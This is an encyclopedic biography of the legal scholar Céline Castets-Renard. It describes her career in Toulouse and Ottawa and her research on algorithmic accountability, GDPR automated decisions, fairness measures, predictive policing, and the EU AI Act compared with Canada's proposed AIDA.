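# Céline Castets-Renard: career, main works and advisory roles in AI law

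## From copyright law in Toulouse to AI law in Ottawa

Céline Castets-Renard is a French legal scholar who studies the law of artificial intelligence (AI), personal data, digital copyright and online platforms, mostly by comparing the European Union, Canada and the United States. She taught at Université Toulouse Capitole from 2002 to 2019 and at the University of Ottawa from 2019 to 2026. Her work has had an effect outside law faculties mainly through the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary guide for companies that make general-purpose AI models such as large language models. She was the vice-chair for copyright in the expert group that worked on the code's transparency and copyright rules.

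The name of Castets-Renard's field changed several times while she was working in it. Interviewed for the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence law* (2023), a Canadian podcast episode, she listed computer law, internet law, digital law and now AI law. She explained that each new technology raises the question of whether ordinary law already covers it and, if not, whether legislators can adapt the rules they wrote for an earlier technology. She saw a case for a law specific to the new technology only when neither was enough. By 2023 she thought AI had reached that point. Systems that change as they learn, and that their users do not fully understand, are hard to reconcile with existing duties to be transparent and to explain decisions, for instance on a loan or a visa.

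### Training and doctoral thesis

Castets-Renard studied from 1994 to 1998 at the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan, one of a few French state schools that select students by competitive examination and prepare them for teaching and research. Students at these schools usually also take degrees at ordinary universities, which explains why her dates overlap. The University of Ottawa's archived profile, *Céline Castets-Renard*, lists a master's degree in business law from Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne in 1996 and a DEA from the Université de Montpellier in 1998. The DEA (*diplôme d'études approfondies*) was a one-year research degree taken before the doctorate. France replaced it with the research master's in the 2000s.

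Between the two degrees, in 1997, she passed the *agrégation du secondaire* in law, economics and management, a national competition for senior teaching posts in secondary schools. French universities recruit many of their law professors through a separate *agrégation*, taken much later in a career.

She then earned her doctorate in copyright law from Université Paris-Sud in 2001, supervised by Pierre Sirinelli, a specialist in French copyright. The Federation lists the university as Paris-Sud, while Ottawa lists it as Paris-Saclay, the university that replaced it in 2020.

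She told the Federation that she had chosen the field partly because contract and liability law, the classic subjects, already had plenty of scholars, and she doubted that she could ask big new questions there. She also wanted a field that was still changing. Her interest in the social effects of technology came later.

The thesis was more theoretical than that might suggest. Its published version, *Notions à contenu variable et droit d'auteur* (Castets-Renard, 2003), published in Paris by L'Harmattan, dealt with copyright's "notions with variable content", legal terms that legislators leave open so that judges settle their meaning case by case and can let it shift over time. "Good faith" is a familiar example from contract law. The phrase was already used in legal theory. Perelman (1984), the Belgian philosopher of law and argument, had edited a volume on such notions with Raymond Vander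 Elst.

In *Ce sont les regardeurs qui font les tableaux*, Cabay calls the "work" the keystone of copyright protection and points out that no text defines it precisely. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives only an incomplete list of examples, and later treaties refer back to Berne. Courts therefore have to decide what counts as a work, and French courts do so largely by asking whether the thing is original.

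Originality, in turn, has no fixed meaning. For a novel or a painting, French judges traditionally looked for the imprint of the author's personality. That test is hard to apply to a computer program, because the task determines much of what the programmer writes. In 1986 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for private law, accepted that a program could be original if its author had made an intellectual contribution that went beyond applying an automatic and constraining logic.

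Open notions of this sort allow an old statute to cover a new technology without a vote in parliament, but an author or a software company can't be sure beforehand what a court will decide. In the podcast interview, two decades after the thesis, Castets-Renard described AI legislation as an attempt to balance precision and legal certainty against room for technical change. This problem is similar to the one she started with, though the similarity isn't enough to show that her later positions came from the thesis.

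### Seventeen years in Toulouse

Université Toulouse Capitole hired her in 2002 as a *maître de conférences* in private law, a permanent post and the lower of the two main ranks in French universities. She reached the upper rank, *professeur des universités*, in 2012. English-language biographies variously translate her 2002 post as "lecturer", "senior lecturer" or simply "professor".

Her teaching steadily broadened beyond copyright. Her Université Toulouse Capitole staff page, *Celine Castets-Renard*, lists courses in digital law, personal data law, intellectual property and the criminal law of computing, and one on cybersecurity, cybersurveillance and cyberterrorism. She also founded and directed a master's degree for future digital lawyers, *Droit et Informatique - Juristes du numérique*. From 2014 to 2019 she was assistant director of IRDEIC, the university's research institute for European,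 international and comparative law. In 2014 she also ran a conference on personal data protection in Europe, and the legal publisher Larcier released the proceedings.

Castets-Renard's textbook on internet law, published by Montchrestien in 2009, best marks the change. It covered French and European rules together, and a second edition followed in 2012. The University of Ottawa's *Céline Castets-Renard*, the biography on the website of her first Ottawa chair, describes it as one of the first French books on the subject. That description may be generous, since the university is praising its own professor, but by 2009 she was certainly writing for students about a field that many law faculties did not yet teach as a separate subject.

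In October 2015 she became a junior member of the Institut Universitaire de France (IUF), which selects academics from across France and gives them time and money for research while they stay in their own posts. Junior memberships are for scholars earlier in their careers and last five years. Her project was on the "normative regulation of the digital world". In French legal writing, "normative" can cover technical standards and codes of conduct as well as statutes. Ottawa dates the membership to 2015-2019 in one place and to 2015-2020 in another. The later end date fits the five-year term, and the earlier one probably reflects her departure from Toulouse in 2019.

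### New Caledonia, New York and Yale

Her first long stay away from Toulouse was at the university of New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific with a large Indigenous population. There she researched intellectual property and the protection of Indigenous traditional knowledge. Copyright fits such knowledge poorly because it is designed for works with an identifiable author and it expires, whereas a community may hold a design or a remedy in common and pass it down for generations.

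The date of this stay is uncertain. The university's archived profile gives 2010-2011, while the biography on the chair's website and an older faculty biography from the University of Ottawa give 2011-2012. The two biographies share much of their wording, and one may have been copied from the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Her IUF membership then gave her time to work in the United States. From 2017 to 2019 she was a visiting scholar and adjunct professor at Fordham Law School in New York on a Fulbright scholarship. In 2018-2019 she was also a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a law and technology research centre (listed in the Ottawa biographies as the "Internet Society Project"). She already knew Joel Reidenberg, a Fordham professor who sat with her on the scientific committee of Vincent Gautrais's research chair at the Université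 de Montréal.

She was invited for shorter visits to Washington University in St. Louis, the China University of Political Science and Law, Osaka and Rikkyo in Japan, Hanoi, Université Gaston Berger in Senegal, Tec de Monterrey in Mexico and Carlos III in Madrid. In 2010 she was also a guest professor at Université Laval in Quebec. That visit, the Montreal committee and a research group linking Laval, McGill and Montréal had given her about a decade of Canadian connections by the time she moved.

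### Ottawa and its two chairs

In July 2019 she became a full professor in the Civil Law Section of the University of Ottawa's Faculty of Law. The faculty has two sections because Canada has two traditions of private law. Quebec uses a civil code and a system derived largely from French law, while the other provinces follow English common law. A scholar with French training could therefore join the Civil Law Section without starting again in an unfamiliar system. She also joined the university's Centre for Law, Technology and Society.

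Six months later, she received her first Canadian research chair, a fixed-term award that a professor holds on top of the ordinary post to pursue a stated programme of research. The University of Ottawa named her University Research Chair for five years from 1 January 2020, and its announcement gave the subject as accountable AI "in a Global World" (later biographies have "in a Global Context"). By then she also held a chair in Toulouse, at the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI), a publicly funded French institute for AI research.

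AI now appeared in the titles of her books. ANITI's *Objectives of the chair* lists a 388-page book from October 2020, *Marché unique numérique et intelligence artificielle*, on the EU's digital single market and AI. From 2021 to 2023 she was also an expert member of the European Commission's observatory on the economy of online platforms. By the end of her time in Ottawa, the university credited her with more than a hundred articles and conference papers, two monographs, three textbooks and four edited or co-edited books.

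Her second chair was a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair in the international and comparative law of AI. A University Research Chair is an award by one university to one of its own professors, while the Canada Research Chairs are a federal programme run jointly by three national research councils. The programme spends up to $311 million a year, according to the University of Ottawa's *Where AI meets law*. Tier 1 chairs are for researchers whom their peers regard as world leaders. They last seven years, with one possible renewal, compared with five years for Tier 2 chairs. Under the terms in Canada Research Chairs' *Nominate a Chair*, the $200,000 a year for a Tier 1 chair goes to the institution and not to the professor personally.

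Her Canada Research Chair appears to have begun in 2024, and the dates in the archived profile, 2019-2026, cannot be right. The University of Ottawa's *Céline Castets-Renard*, an announcement of a research prize she won in 2025, dates the chair to 2024. *Where AI meets law* presents the chair as new and mentions her appointment to the Code of Practice group "earlier this fall", which was also in 2024. *Céline Castets-Renard awarded Canada Research Chair in International and Comparative Law* describes her as "previously" the University Research Chair, a position that the archived profile itself dates to 2020-2024. Canada Research Chairs also does not let a new chair start before the month in which it notifies the university of the award, so nobody could have backdated this one by five years. Most likely someone copied the dates of her professorship onto the line for the chair.

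The 2025 prize was the University of Ottawa Award for Excellence in Research, in the humanities stream, a $2,500 award presented by the association of the university's professors. Université Paris Dauphine - PSL's *Compte rendu de la conférence Femmes et droit de l’IA* (2026) lists her as a visiting professor there from September to December 2025 and summarises her 1 December lecture on women and AI law. On 12 December she chaired a round table on governance by risk, with speakers from Airbus and the defence company Thales, at Dauphine's *Workshop sur la mise en oeuvre de l’AI Act* (2025). The programme still listed her affiliation as the University of Ottawa.

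She left Ottawa in 2026. Her archived university profile gives that year as the end of both her professorship and her Canada Research Chair, without a month or reason. She had held the chair for roughly two years of a seven-year term that began in 2024. None of the biographies from Ottawa, Toulouse or Dauphine lists a post after Ottawa. The archived profile still lists the ANITI chair in the present tense, but the university warns that the text may be out of date, so it is poor evidence of where she works now.

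### The two EU laws

Two EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state, recur throughout her work on AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people. It also limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, took effect in August 2024. The University of Ottawa calls it the world's first binding legislation on AI, but "first general law" would be safer, since narrower binding rules already existed. The Act bans some uses of AI, puts heavier duties on "high-risk" ones in areas such as recruitment and education, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

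The GDPR and the AI Act overlap but still leave gaps. In her Dauphine lecture, Castets-Renard gave the example of apps that collect data on women's reproductive cycles. The GDPR protects this data as sensitive, but AI systems that use it are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems.

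## Holding algorithms to account: research at the two chairs

The chairs that Castets-Renard held in Toulouse and Ottawa from around 2020 both had accountability in their titles. She uses the word to mean that whoever builds or uses an AI system must show that it meets legal requirements and answer for the harm it does. *Accountability of Algorithms in the GDPR and Beyond* (Castets-Renard, 2019) places this duty on the "data holder", the company or public body that processes people's data. The holder must comply with the law and have a mechanism to ensure compliance, and it may be liable if its negligence leads to harm.

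She did not think transparency could do the same job. A bank could publish the code of its lending software without helping a rejected applicant understand the decision. The code may also change, a system that learns from data partly generates its own rules, and trade secret law often lets the owner refuse to disclose anything. Explainability is narrower still. It means that someone can say which factors produced a result, but a bank could explain a refusal well and still have discriminated. She found ethical principles too vague to enforce and self-regulation too weak, so she wanted binding rules.

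She was also wary of "fairness" as a standard, because people disagree about what it requires. She cites, for example, a tool for predicting reoffending that gives men higher risk scores than women. The scores may be accurate on average, but it is far from obvious that a court should judge a man by his sex.

Castets-Renard draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's list of obstacles to accountability for software: many people work on one system, errors are almost inevitable, it is tempting to blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. She saw these obstacles as reasons to make accountability a legal duty.

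### A refused loan under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision about them that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The bank can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. Under guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The Working Party also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so the applicant doesn't have to object first. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which concerned a German credit-scoring agency.

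Three exceptions still allow many automated decisions. The bank may automate its decision if this is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A loan is a contract, so the bank would probably try the first exception, but it would have to show that no less intrusive method would work. The bank can easily collect consent with a tick-box, but few applicants who tick it will understand what they have agreed to.

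Even under the contract or consent exception, the applicant can contest the decision, explain her side and ask for a human to intervene. Other articles give her the right to know that the bank used an automated system, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to correct wrong data, including the score itself.

Castets-Renard thought this gave the applicant too little protection. The applicant could contest the refusal, but the bank did not have to reconsider it, or to use a person if it did. (A 2018 British law did let people request a new decision that was not solely automated.) Any person the applicant reached might be unable to review a model that the bank had bought from someone else. The word "solely" was another weakness, because a bank could pretend that staff had taken part in the decision, and staff who do take part find it hard to depart from the machine's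 suggestion.

Above all, Castets-Renard argued that the GDPR gave the applicant no right to learn why the bank had refused *her*. The preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached but isn't binding. Scholars were already split. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had reached the same conclusion in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, while a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2018) defended a right to explanation based on the context of the provisions. The post added that both camps were missing the GDPR's broader accountability requirement. Castets-Renard qualified her view, writing that it was "too early" to affirm such a right because nobody knew how the Court of Justice would read the text.

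The court has since taken the opposite view. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, an authority or court has to weigh the competing interests. This part of the 2019 article is therefore out of date, though its reading was reasonable at the time.

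Her doubt about enforcement, that many national data protection authorities had the resources to inspect complex algorithms, has held up better. Ljungholm (2026) finds that they still lack the training and resources, and argues that the gaps in Article 22 and the AI Act do the most harm to ethnic minorities, migrants and people with disabilities.

National laws also varied more than she thought a single market should allow. Germany added an exception for some insurance decisions, and Ireland's exceptions seemed to her neither clear nor strict. France gave people a right to an individual explanation, but only for decisions by public bodies. Its Constitutional Council also barred those bodies from relying solely on an algorithm if disclosing its principles would reveal a protected secret, or if the algorithm could rewrite its own rules without their control and validation. A bank customer in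 France could ask only for the rules and main characteristics of the processing, except anything secret.

Castets-Renard wanted to extend the French approach to private companies. She writes in one place that secret algorithms could still be used under it, and in another that they could not. The first statement fits the Council's decision better, because an owner can often explain how a program works without revealing the code.

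She also proposed that organisations disclose a system's existence, its purpose, the data it uses and how well it performs. Scholars or regulators should be able to audit it, which they can often do without the source code. She wanted a strong regulator whose powers would cover consumer and competition law. She also wanted a separate statute for algorithmic decisions. Data protection law gives rights to individuals, but an algorithm can disadvantage a whole group without using personal data.

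### Measuring discrimination

Auditing the bank for discrimination requires deciding how to measure it. Castets-Renard had worked on this with three statisticians, Philippe Besse, Aurélien Garivier and Jean-Michel Loubes. Their paper *Can Everyday AI be Ethical?* (2018) set three conditions for an acceptable automated decision. It must not discriminate against protected groups, a human must take responsibility for it and be able to explain it, and it must be as accurate as possible.

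For individuals, they adapted a method that French anti-racism groups use to test employers. A tester sends two CVs that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compares the replies. With an algorithm, an auditor can switch the recorded sex of every applicant, run the program again and see whose result changes. This works only if the data includes sex. Deleting that column doesn't prevent bias, because shopping habits or location data can reveal much the same information, and the deletion makes the bias harder to find.

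French law dealt almost entirely with discrimination against individuals. For groups, the article turned to "disparate impact", a measure that American courts have used since the 1970s:

DI = P(Y = 1 | S = 0) / P(Y = 1 | S = 1)

Here Y = 1 is a favourable decision, S = 0 means that the person belongs to the protected group and S = 1 that they don't. DI is therefore the protected group's success rate divided by everyone else's. These invented figures show how it works for a bank:

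| Group | Applicants | Loans approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 480 | 60% |

The ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. By the American rule of thumb, anything below 0.8 suggests discrimination, although an employer can defend itself by showing that its criteria are necessary to the business. (The English translation has "above 0.8", which is a slip. The French text of *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018) has it the right way round.)

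The authors recommended calculating a confidence interval instead of only comparing the ratio with 0.8. In the invented example, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.87. The bank appears to be in breach based on the single figure, but the data is also compatible with a permitted ratio.

A good ratio would not prove an algorithm fair either, as the authors showed with COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its maker argued that scores and overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were much more likely to have received a high score. Both could be right, because if one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, an imperfect tool that meets the maker's tests will wrongly flag more of that group's members who do not reoffend. Saporta, in *Équité,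 explicabilité, paradoxes et biais*, cites a count of more than twenty fairness measures, some of them incompatible. Besse and colleagues conceded that no law specified which to choose, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn "do not discriminate" into a technical test.

They were also more cautious about legislation than Castets-Renard was on her own. They thought it too early for new statutes, except perhaps a duty to publish error rates, as French pollsters must publish margins of error. In the meantime they favoured codes of practice and a quality label that companies could earn by passing an independent audit. A year later she was calling for binding rules and a powerful regulator. She may not have changed her mind, since she had presented the Fordham article at a workshop in April 2018 and the statisticians may have been more hesitant than she was.

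### Predictive policing

Police forces use predictive software to decide where to send patrols or, less often, whom to watch. In *Human Rights and Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Predictive Policing*, Castets-Renard (2021) argued that Europe's fundamental rights and ethical principles were adequate in theory but needed a practical tool to enforce them. She proposed the algorithmic impact assessment, in which an organisation examines how a system could affect people's rights and how to reduce the risks.

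Her main example was PredPol, an American program that forecasts where crime will happen from past police records, using statistical models like those that seismologists use. In New York, 83% of the people police stopped under stop-and-frisk between 2004 and 2012 were Black or Hispanic. When police follow forecasts based on such records, they send more patrols to the same neighbourhoods and record more crime there, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. The choice of offence also affects where police go. PredPol dealt mainly with burglary and car theft, and a map of white-collar crime would highlight different areas. Kent Police adopted the software in 2013 and dropped it in 2018, and it was hard to prove that it had reduced crime.

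The GDPR helps little here. A forecast about a street may involve no personal data, and governments can write exceptions for themselves.

PredPol's founders responded to the charge of bias by stressing that they audited their data. Castets-Renard partly agreed, accepting that the program was no more biased than the records it learned from. That is hard to reconcile with her own account of the feedback loop, in which the software makes the records worse.

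A more basic disagreement is over whether police should have these systems at all. The Justice Gap reports that Amnesty International wants a ban on data-based predictive policing, or at least a public register. An impact assessment could make a bad system look respectable, especially if the police write it themselves. Two civil society organisations, ECNL and Data & Society, see existing human rights assessments as a limited means of accountability and want affected communities to have a real part in them. Castets-Renard argued that the tools can help to prevent crime and manage patrols, provided that a forecast is never sufficient reason to stop or question someone. That position is defensible if the software works, but given her own evidence about PredPol, the case for a ban looks stronger than she allowed. The AI Act later banned predictions that a particular person will offend if they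 rest solely on profiling, but left most forecasting about places alone.

### Content moderation

In *Algorithmic Content Moderation on Social Media in EU Law: Illusion of Perfect Enforcement* (2020), Castets-Renard examined the software that social media companies use to find and remove illegal posts. EU law required platforms to remove illegal content once they had notice of it, and policymakers were pressing them to look for it themselves. Because software can check every post, it seems able to catch every illegal one.

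She called this an illusion because someone first has to decide what is illegal, and that often depends on context. The same footage of an attack may be propaganda in one post and journalism in another. Platforms also tend to remove too much. Because their systems are opaque, outsiders can't easily check whether platforms are applying the law or their own preferences. She proposed more transparency and new rights for users to challenge removals in or out of court.

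No court or team of moderators could read everything people post, and illegal material does damage while it waits for review. Castets-Renard accepted that platforms need automation, so she asked for appeals rather than an end to filtering. But appeals come late, and a user who wins one after a month may find that nobody cares about the video any more. *The digital prior restraints* (Vargas, 2025) compares upload filters with government orders that stop a newspaper from publishing. In 1971 three US Supreme Court judges complained that they had less than a week to rule on one such case, over a secret report on the Vietnam War, whereas filters now make millions of decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gave users reasons for removals and ways to contest them, much as Castets-Renard had proposed, but left this problem of timing largely unsolved.

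### How the chairs worked

A lawyer and two technical researchers jointly led the Toulouse chair, "Law, Accountability and Social Trust in AI". Laurent Risser, a research engineer in applied mathematics, worked on detecting and correcting bias and on making neural networks easier to interpret. Sylvain Cussat-Blanc, a computer scientist, worked on genetic programming, which evolves programs by repeatedly varying and selecting them, and can produce ones that people can read.

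In *Chaire "Law, Accountability and Social Trust in A.I."*, a set of slides introducing the chair, Castets-Renard, Cussat-Blanc and Risser divided its work into norms and tools. The lawyers would help develop rules, and the technical researchers would build ways to interpret systems and study how to certify them. The slides used "accountability" more loosely than the Fordham article did, as a heading that also covered transparency, auditability and liability.

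ANITI names the Gendarmerie Nationale, one of France's two national police forces, and the Oncopole, a cancer centre in Toulouse, among the partners. Colonel Patrick Perrot of the Gendarmerie, who has a doctorate in AI, was a member of the chair. A police partner could make researchers reluctant to criticise the police. The chapter on predictive policing is critical, but mainly of American companies. Castets-Renard also led the ethics work in COALA, an EU-funded project on AI assistants for factory workers, and chaired its ethics board.

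Her 2020 monograph, *Marché unique numérique et intelligence artificielle*, examined the digital single market. The Fordham article had argued that the GDPR failed to deliver such a market for automated decisions.

A later ANITI chair is called "AI Law and Governance in a Global Economy". ANITI's account of the first chair gives no dates or members for it, and it is unclear whether the chair has continued since she left Ottawa.

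The Ottawa chair was mostly a team of lawyers and law students. Its coordinator, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, had published on machine learning and online political debate, and wrote with Castets-Renard on AI in the COVID-19 pandemic. The University of Ottawa's *Our team* page lists projects on racial profiling, women and AI, education, and the use of AI against COVID-19 in Senegal and Mali, for which the team included a data scientist. Ronan Pons linked the two chairs through his doctoral thesis on explaining algorithmic decisions, which Toulouse and Ottawa jointly supervised.

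Some of the student researchers became Castets-Renard's co-authors. The chair's list of chapters in peer-reviewed books includes two she wrote with Simon Robichaud-Durand on software that monitors students during online exams, which spread when the pandemic closed campuses. In one, they looked for ways to reduce the risk to students' privacy, and in the other they assessed whether Canadian law on personal data and AI protected students well enough. With M. Niane and Olga Abimana, she also argued for AI suited to social and community values, using Ubuntu in Senegal as the example. Ubuntu is an African ethical tradition in which people become fully human through their relations with others. The GDPR, by contrast, mostly treats the person facing an algorithm as an individual with a claim against a company.

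### One law for AI or many

The largest product of the Toulouse chair was a collective book on AI law that Castets-Renard edited with Jessica Eynard, a law lecturer at Université Toulouse Capitole. According to ANITI's *"Law, accountability and social trust in AI" chair*, it runs to about 920 pages and has 40 authors from France, Canada, Belgium, the United States, Mexico, Brazil and Senegal. The editors had planned for more than 50, including some from Japan. ANITI dates the book to 2022, and the editors presented it in Toulouse in May 2023. The Belgian publisher Bruylant published it in French, with an English edition to follow.

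The question in the book's subtitle is whether AI needs "sectoral rules" or a "comprehensive regime". Much of the book covers individual sectors, including public administration, the courts, policing, health and competition. Perrot wrote about using AI for security, including to anticipate crime, and Cussat-Blanc co-wrote a chapter on medicine. Eynard asked whether AI can reliably and lawfully check people's ages online.

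Castets-Renard's earlier work offered support for both sector-specific rules and a general law. With the statisticians, she had observed that a patient and the target of an advert need different kinds of explanation, which favours rules for each sector. In the Fordham article, she wanted one law for algorithmic decisions and one strong regulator, because the problems cut across data protection, consumer law and competition. The European Commission had proposed a general law in April 2021, while the book was in preparation. In a chapter on EU policy, Brunessen Bertrand treats that proposal as a choice for general rules, but with limits. The proposal kept special arrangements for AI in the safety components of products and for AI used by regulated lenders, so banking rules would still partly govern the refused loan.

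## Regulating AI by risk: her comparison of Europe and Canada

The general law on AI that the European Commission proposed in 2021 took a risk-based approach. A company's duties depend on how much harm its system could do, and most of them apply before anyone sells or uses the system. Canada's government proposed a similar law in June 2022, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), as part 3 of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. Castets-Renard compared the two in articles, in a published talk and before a parliamentary committee. She criticized much of AIDA but still wanted Parliament to amend and pass it.

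### One recruitment tool under two laws

The AI Act is usually described as having four levels of risk. An employer could use AI at all four while filling a single job:

| Level of risk | What the AI Act does | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Bans the use | Software that infers candidates' emotions from their faces in a video interview |
| High | Sets duties before sale and during use | Software that filters or ranks applications |
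| Limited | Requires disclosure | A chatbot that answers applicants' questions |
| Minimal | Adds almost nothing | A spam filter on the recruiter's inbox |

Before software that ranks job applications can be sold in the EU, for example, its maker must identify and reduce its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The maker then checks its own compliance, since the Act doesn't require an outside inspector for recruitment software. The employer must put someone competent in charge of the tool and tell applicants about it. A rejected applicant can ask what part the tool played in the decision.

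The government's first version of AIDA had no list on which a maker could look up its product. Castets-Renard and Anne-Sophie Hulin, a law professor at the Université de Sherbrooke, explained the problem in Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, in September 2023. A company had to decide for itself whether its system was "high-impact", under criteria that the government would set later by regulation. If it was, the company had to assess and reduce the risk of physical, psychological or economic harm and of "biased output", meaning output that put someone at a disadvantage, without justification, on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race or sex.

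The government then moved closer to the European method. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, told the House of Commons industry committee in September 2023 that he would consider amendments, and a letter from his department, ISED (2023), followed in November. The amendments named seven areas in which a system would count as high-impact: employment and recruitment, biometric identification, health care, access to services, criminal justice, decisions by courts and administrative bodies, and the moderation of online content. The maker of the ranking software would have known that its tool counted as high-impact, and would have had to assess the tool's adverse effects and test its safeguards before putting it on the market.

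AIDA would still not have covered some employers. It relied on federal powers over criminal law and over international and interprovincial trade, so it might not have applied to a company that built a tool to hire its own staff within one province. The bill also exempted federal institutions, so a federal department could have used the same software without any duties under AIDA.

### Why she wanted duties before sale

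Castets-Renard gave her fullest defence of the approach in a talk at the Université de Montréal in April 2024, which the journal *Lex Electronica* published that year. *L'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (Castets-Renard, 2024) starts from an objection that other legal scholars had made. Checking compliance before sale is a method from product safety, and pharmaceutical companies are used to it. But AI carries out cognitive tasks, and the harms people fear from it include discrimination and loss of privacy. A method designed for unsafe products may not detect violations of fundamental rights well.

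She replied that the alternative, relying on fundamental rights alone, gives people little practical protection, even though those rights have the highest legal rank. Someone has to turn a right to equality into specific duties for the companies that supply AI. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms also governs only relations between the state and individuals, so an applicant rejected by a private company can't invoke it against that company.

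Legislators could instead give individuals new rights against companies, as they did in data protection law. Castets-Renard thought such rights would come too late, because people could claim nothing until a system was on the market and had hurt them, and compensation cannot repair every kind of harm. Duties that apply before sale can stop a dangerous system from reaching anyone. She added that companies also benefit, because they know the rules before they launch a product.

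The point about the Charter is weaker than it looks, because federal and provincial human rights laws already forbid private employers from discriminating. Castets-Renard and Hulin had themselves noted in Policy Options that Quebec's charter applies between private parties. The argument from timing is much better. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software ranked her near the bottom of a list, let alone that it did the same to other women, and if she wins a case two years later, someone else already has the job.

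The same article with Hulin gave more reasons why existing law is hard to apply to AI. One company may supply the data, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth use it, so a claimant can spend years establishing who was responsible. It may also be impossible to prove that an opaque system infringed a right. Existing law did sometimes work, though. Quebec's information commission criticised a school authority for breaching the rules on personal data in public bodies when it used an algorithm to predict which pupils would drop out.

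None of this fully answers the scholars who doubt the product-safety method. Castets-Renard showed that rights alone protect too little, but a check before sale needs a threshold for passing, and a right to equal treatment sets no acceptable level of discrimination. The AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, and a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. A standards committee may therefore choose among the rival measures of fairness. Castets-Renard wrote about certification and standards under the proposed AI Act with Philippe Besse, one of her co-authors on discrimination, in a piece whose French title describes a search for fundamental rights "in the land of compliance".

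In testimony republished on openparliament.ca, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor then at the University of Toronto, told the committee that AIDA and the EU had both concentrated on whether a product harms an individual. She was worried about AI agents that would buy, sell and run websites by themselves, and whose combined effect on an economy no seller could test in advance. Castets-Renard's case for early checks doesn't address this problem, although she did ask Parliament to cover collective and systemic risks as well as individual ones.

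### What she thought AIDA lacked

Her sharpest criticism was that AIDA did not ban any uses of AI. The Commission had proposed banning four, and the EU's negotiators raised the number to eight, including social scoring, subliminal manipulation and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition. Castets-Renard thought the lack of bans in Canada left people less protected. She also thought the country had missed a chance to state which uses are contrary to its values, however the technology develops.

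Castets-Renard told the committee that the large-scale use of facial recognition was an unacceptable risk, but she also thought it naïve to expect the police to give the technology up. Several Canadian forces, including the federal police, had already used Clearview AI, which identifies people by searching a huge collection of photographs. According to the House of Commons transcript (2023), she suggested that the police should be able to use facial recognition only with permission from a judge or an administrative authority, and only for particular purposes or major investigations. AIDA could not have imposed these limits because, she explained, it might have regulated the company selling the software but not the officers using it.

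The exemption for public bodies therefore bothered her. The federal government's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covered, for instance, the software that sorts visa applications. But as she and Hulin pointed out in Policy Options, the directive is an internal policy that leaves out criminal matters and some federal bodies, including the tax agency. She wanted AIDA to cover the public sector, and she wanted the federal government to work with the provinces on whatever it could not regulate alone.

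She was more divided about the undefined terms. She and Hulin accepted that leaving the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations made the Canadian bill more flexible than the EU's, but they thought it also created a lot of uncertainty and let the government, instead of Parliament, decide whom the law would cover. A government paper of March 2023 had set out some criteria, and they wanted these in the law itself. Hadfield disagreed, telling the committee that leaving most of the detail to regulations was sound because a government can change them faster than a statute and make them more technical.

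ChatGPT came out less than six months after the government introduced AIDA, which is a good argument for Hadfield's view. But whether a law applies to hiring software is more than a technical detail, and it belonged in the text, where the November amendments put it. Lists can have gaps, though. Castets-Renard later showed that the AI Act's list of high-risk systems leaves out apps for tracking reproductive cycles.

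She also doubted that anyone would enforce AIDA properly. The bill provided for an AI and data commissioner, a senior official chosen by the minister, with only the powers that the minister delegated. The amendments added powers like those of the federal privacy commissioner. In her April 2024 talk, three days after the federal budget, Castets-Renard put the commissioner's funding at $5 million for 2024-2025. She called this "not enormous" and said much the same about a further $50 million over five years for new AI institutions. Hadfield was less troubled by the commissioner's closeness to the minister because she expected an independent regulator to concentrate on harm and neglect the benefits of innovation.

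AIDA's maximum fine for breaching its ordinary duties was $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The article with Hulin gives the maximum as $25 million or 5%, but the bill kept that penalty for separate offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm. Both were criminal penalties, which Castets-Renard thought might seem excessive. She attributed them to the constitution, which gives the federal government power over criminal law.

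### Was Canada copying Brussels?

Castets-Renard was skeptical of attributing the resemblance between the two laws to the "Brussels effect", a phrase that Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined for the EU's ability to regulate the world market by itself. She thought the phrase had become a catch-all that meant little more than that the EU tends to legislate first on digital matters.

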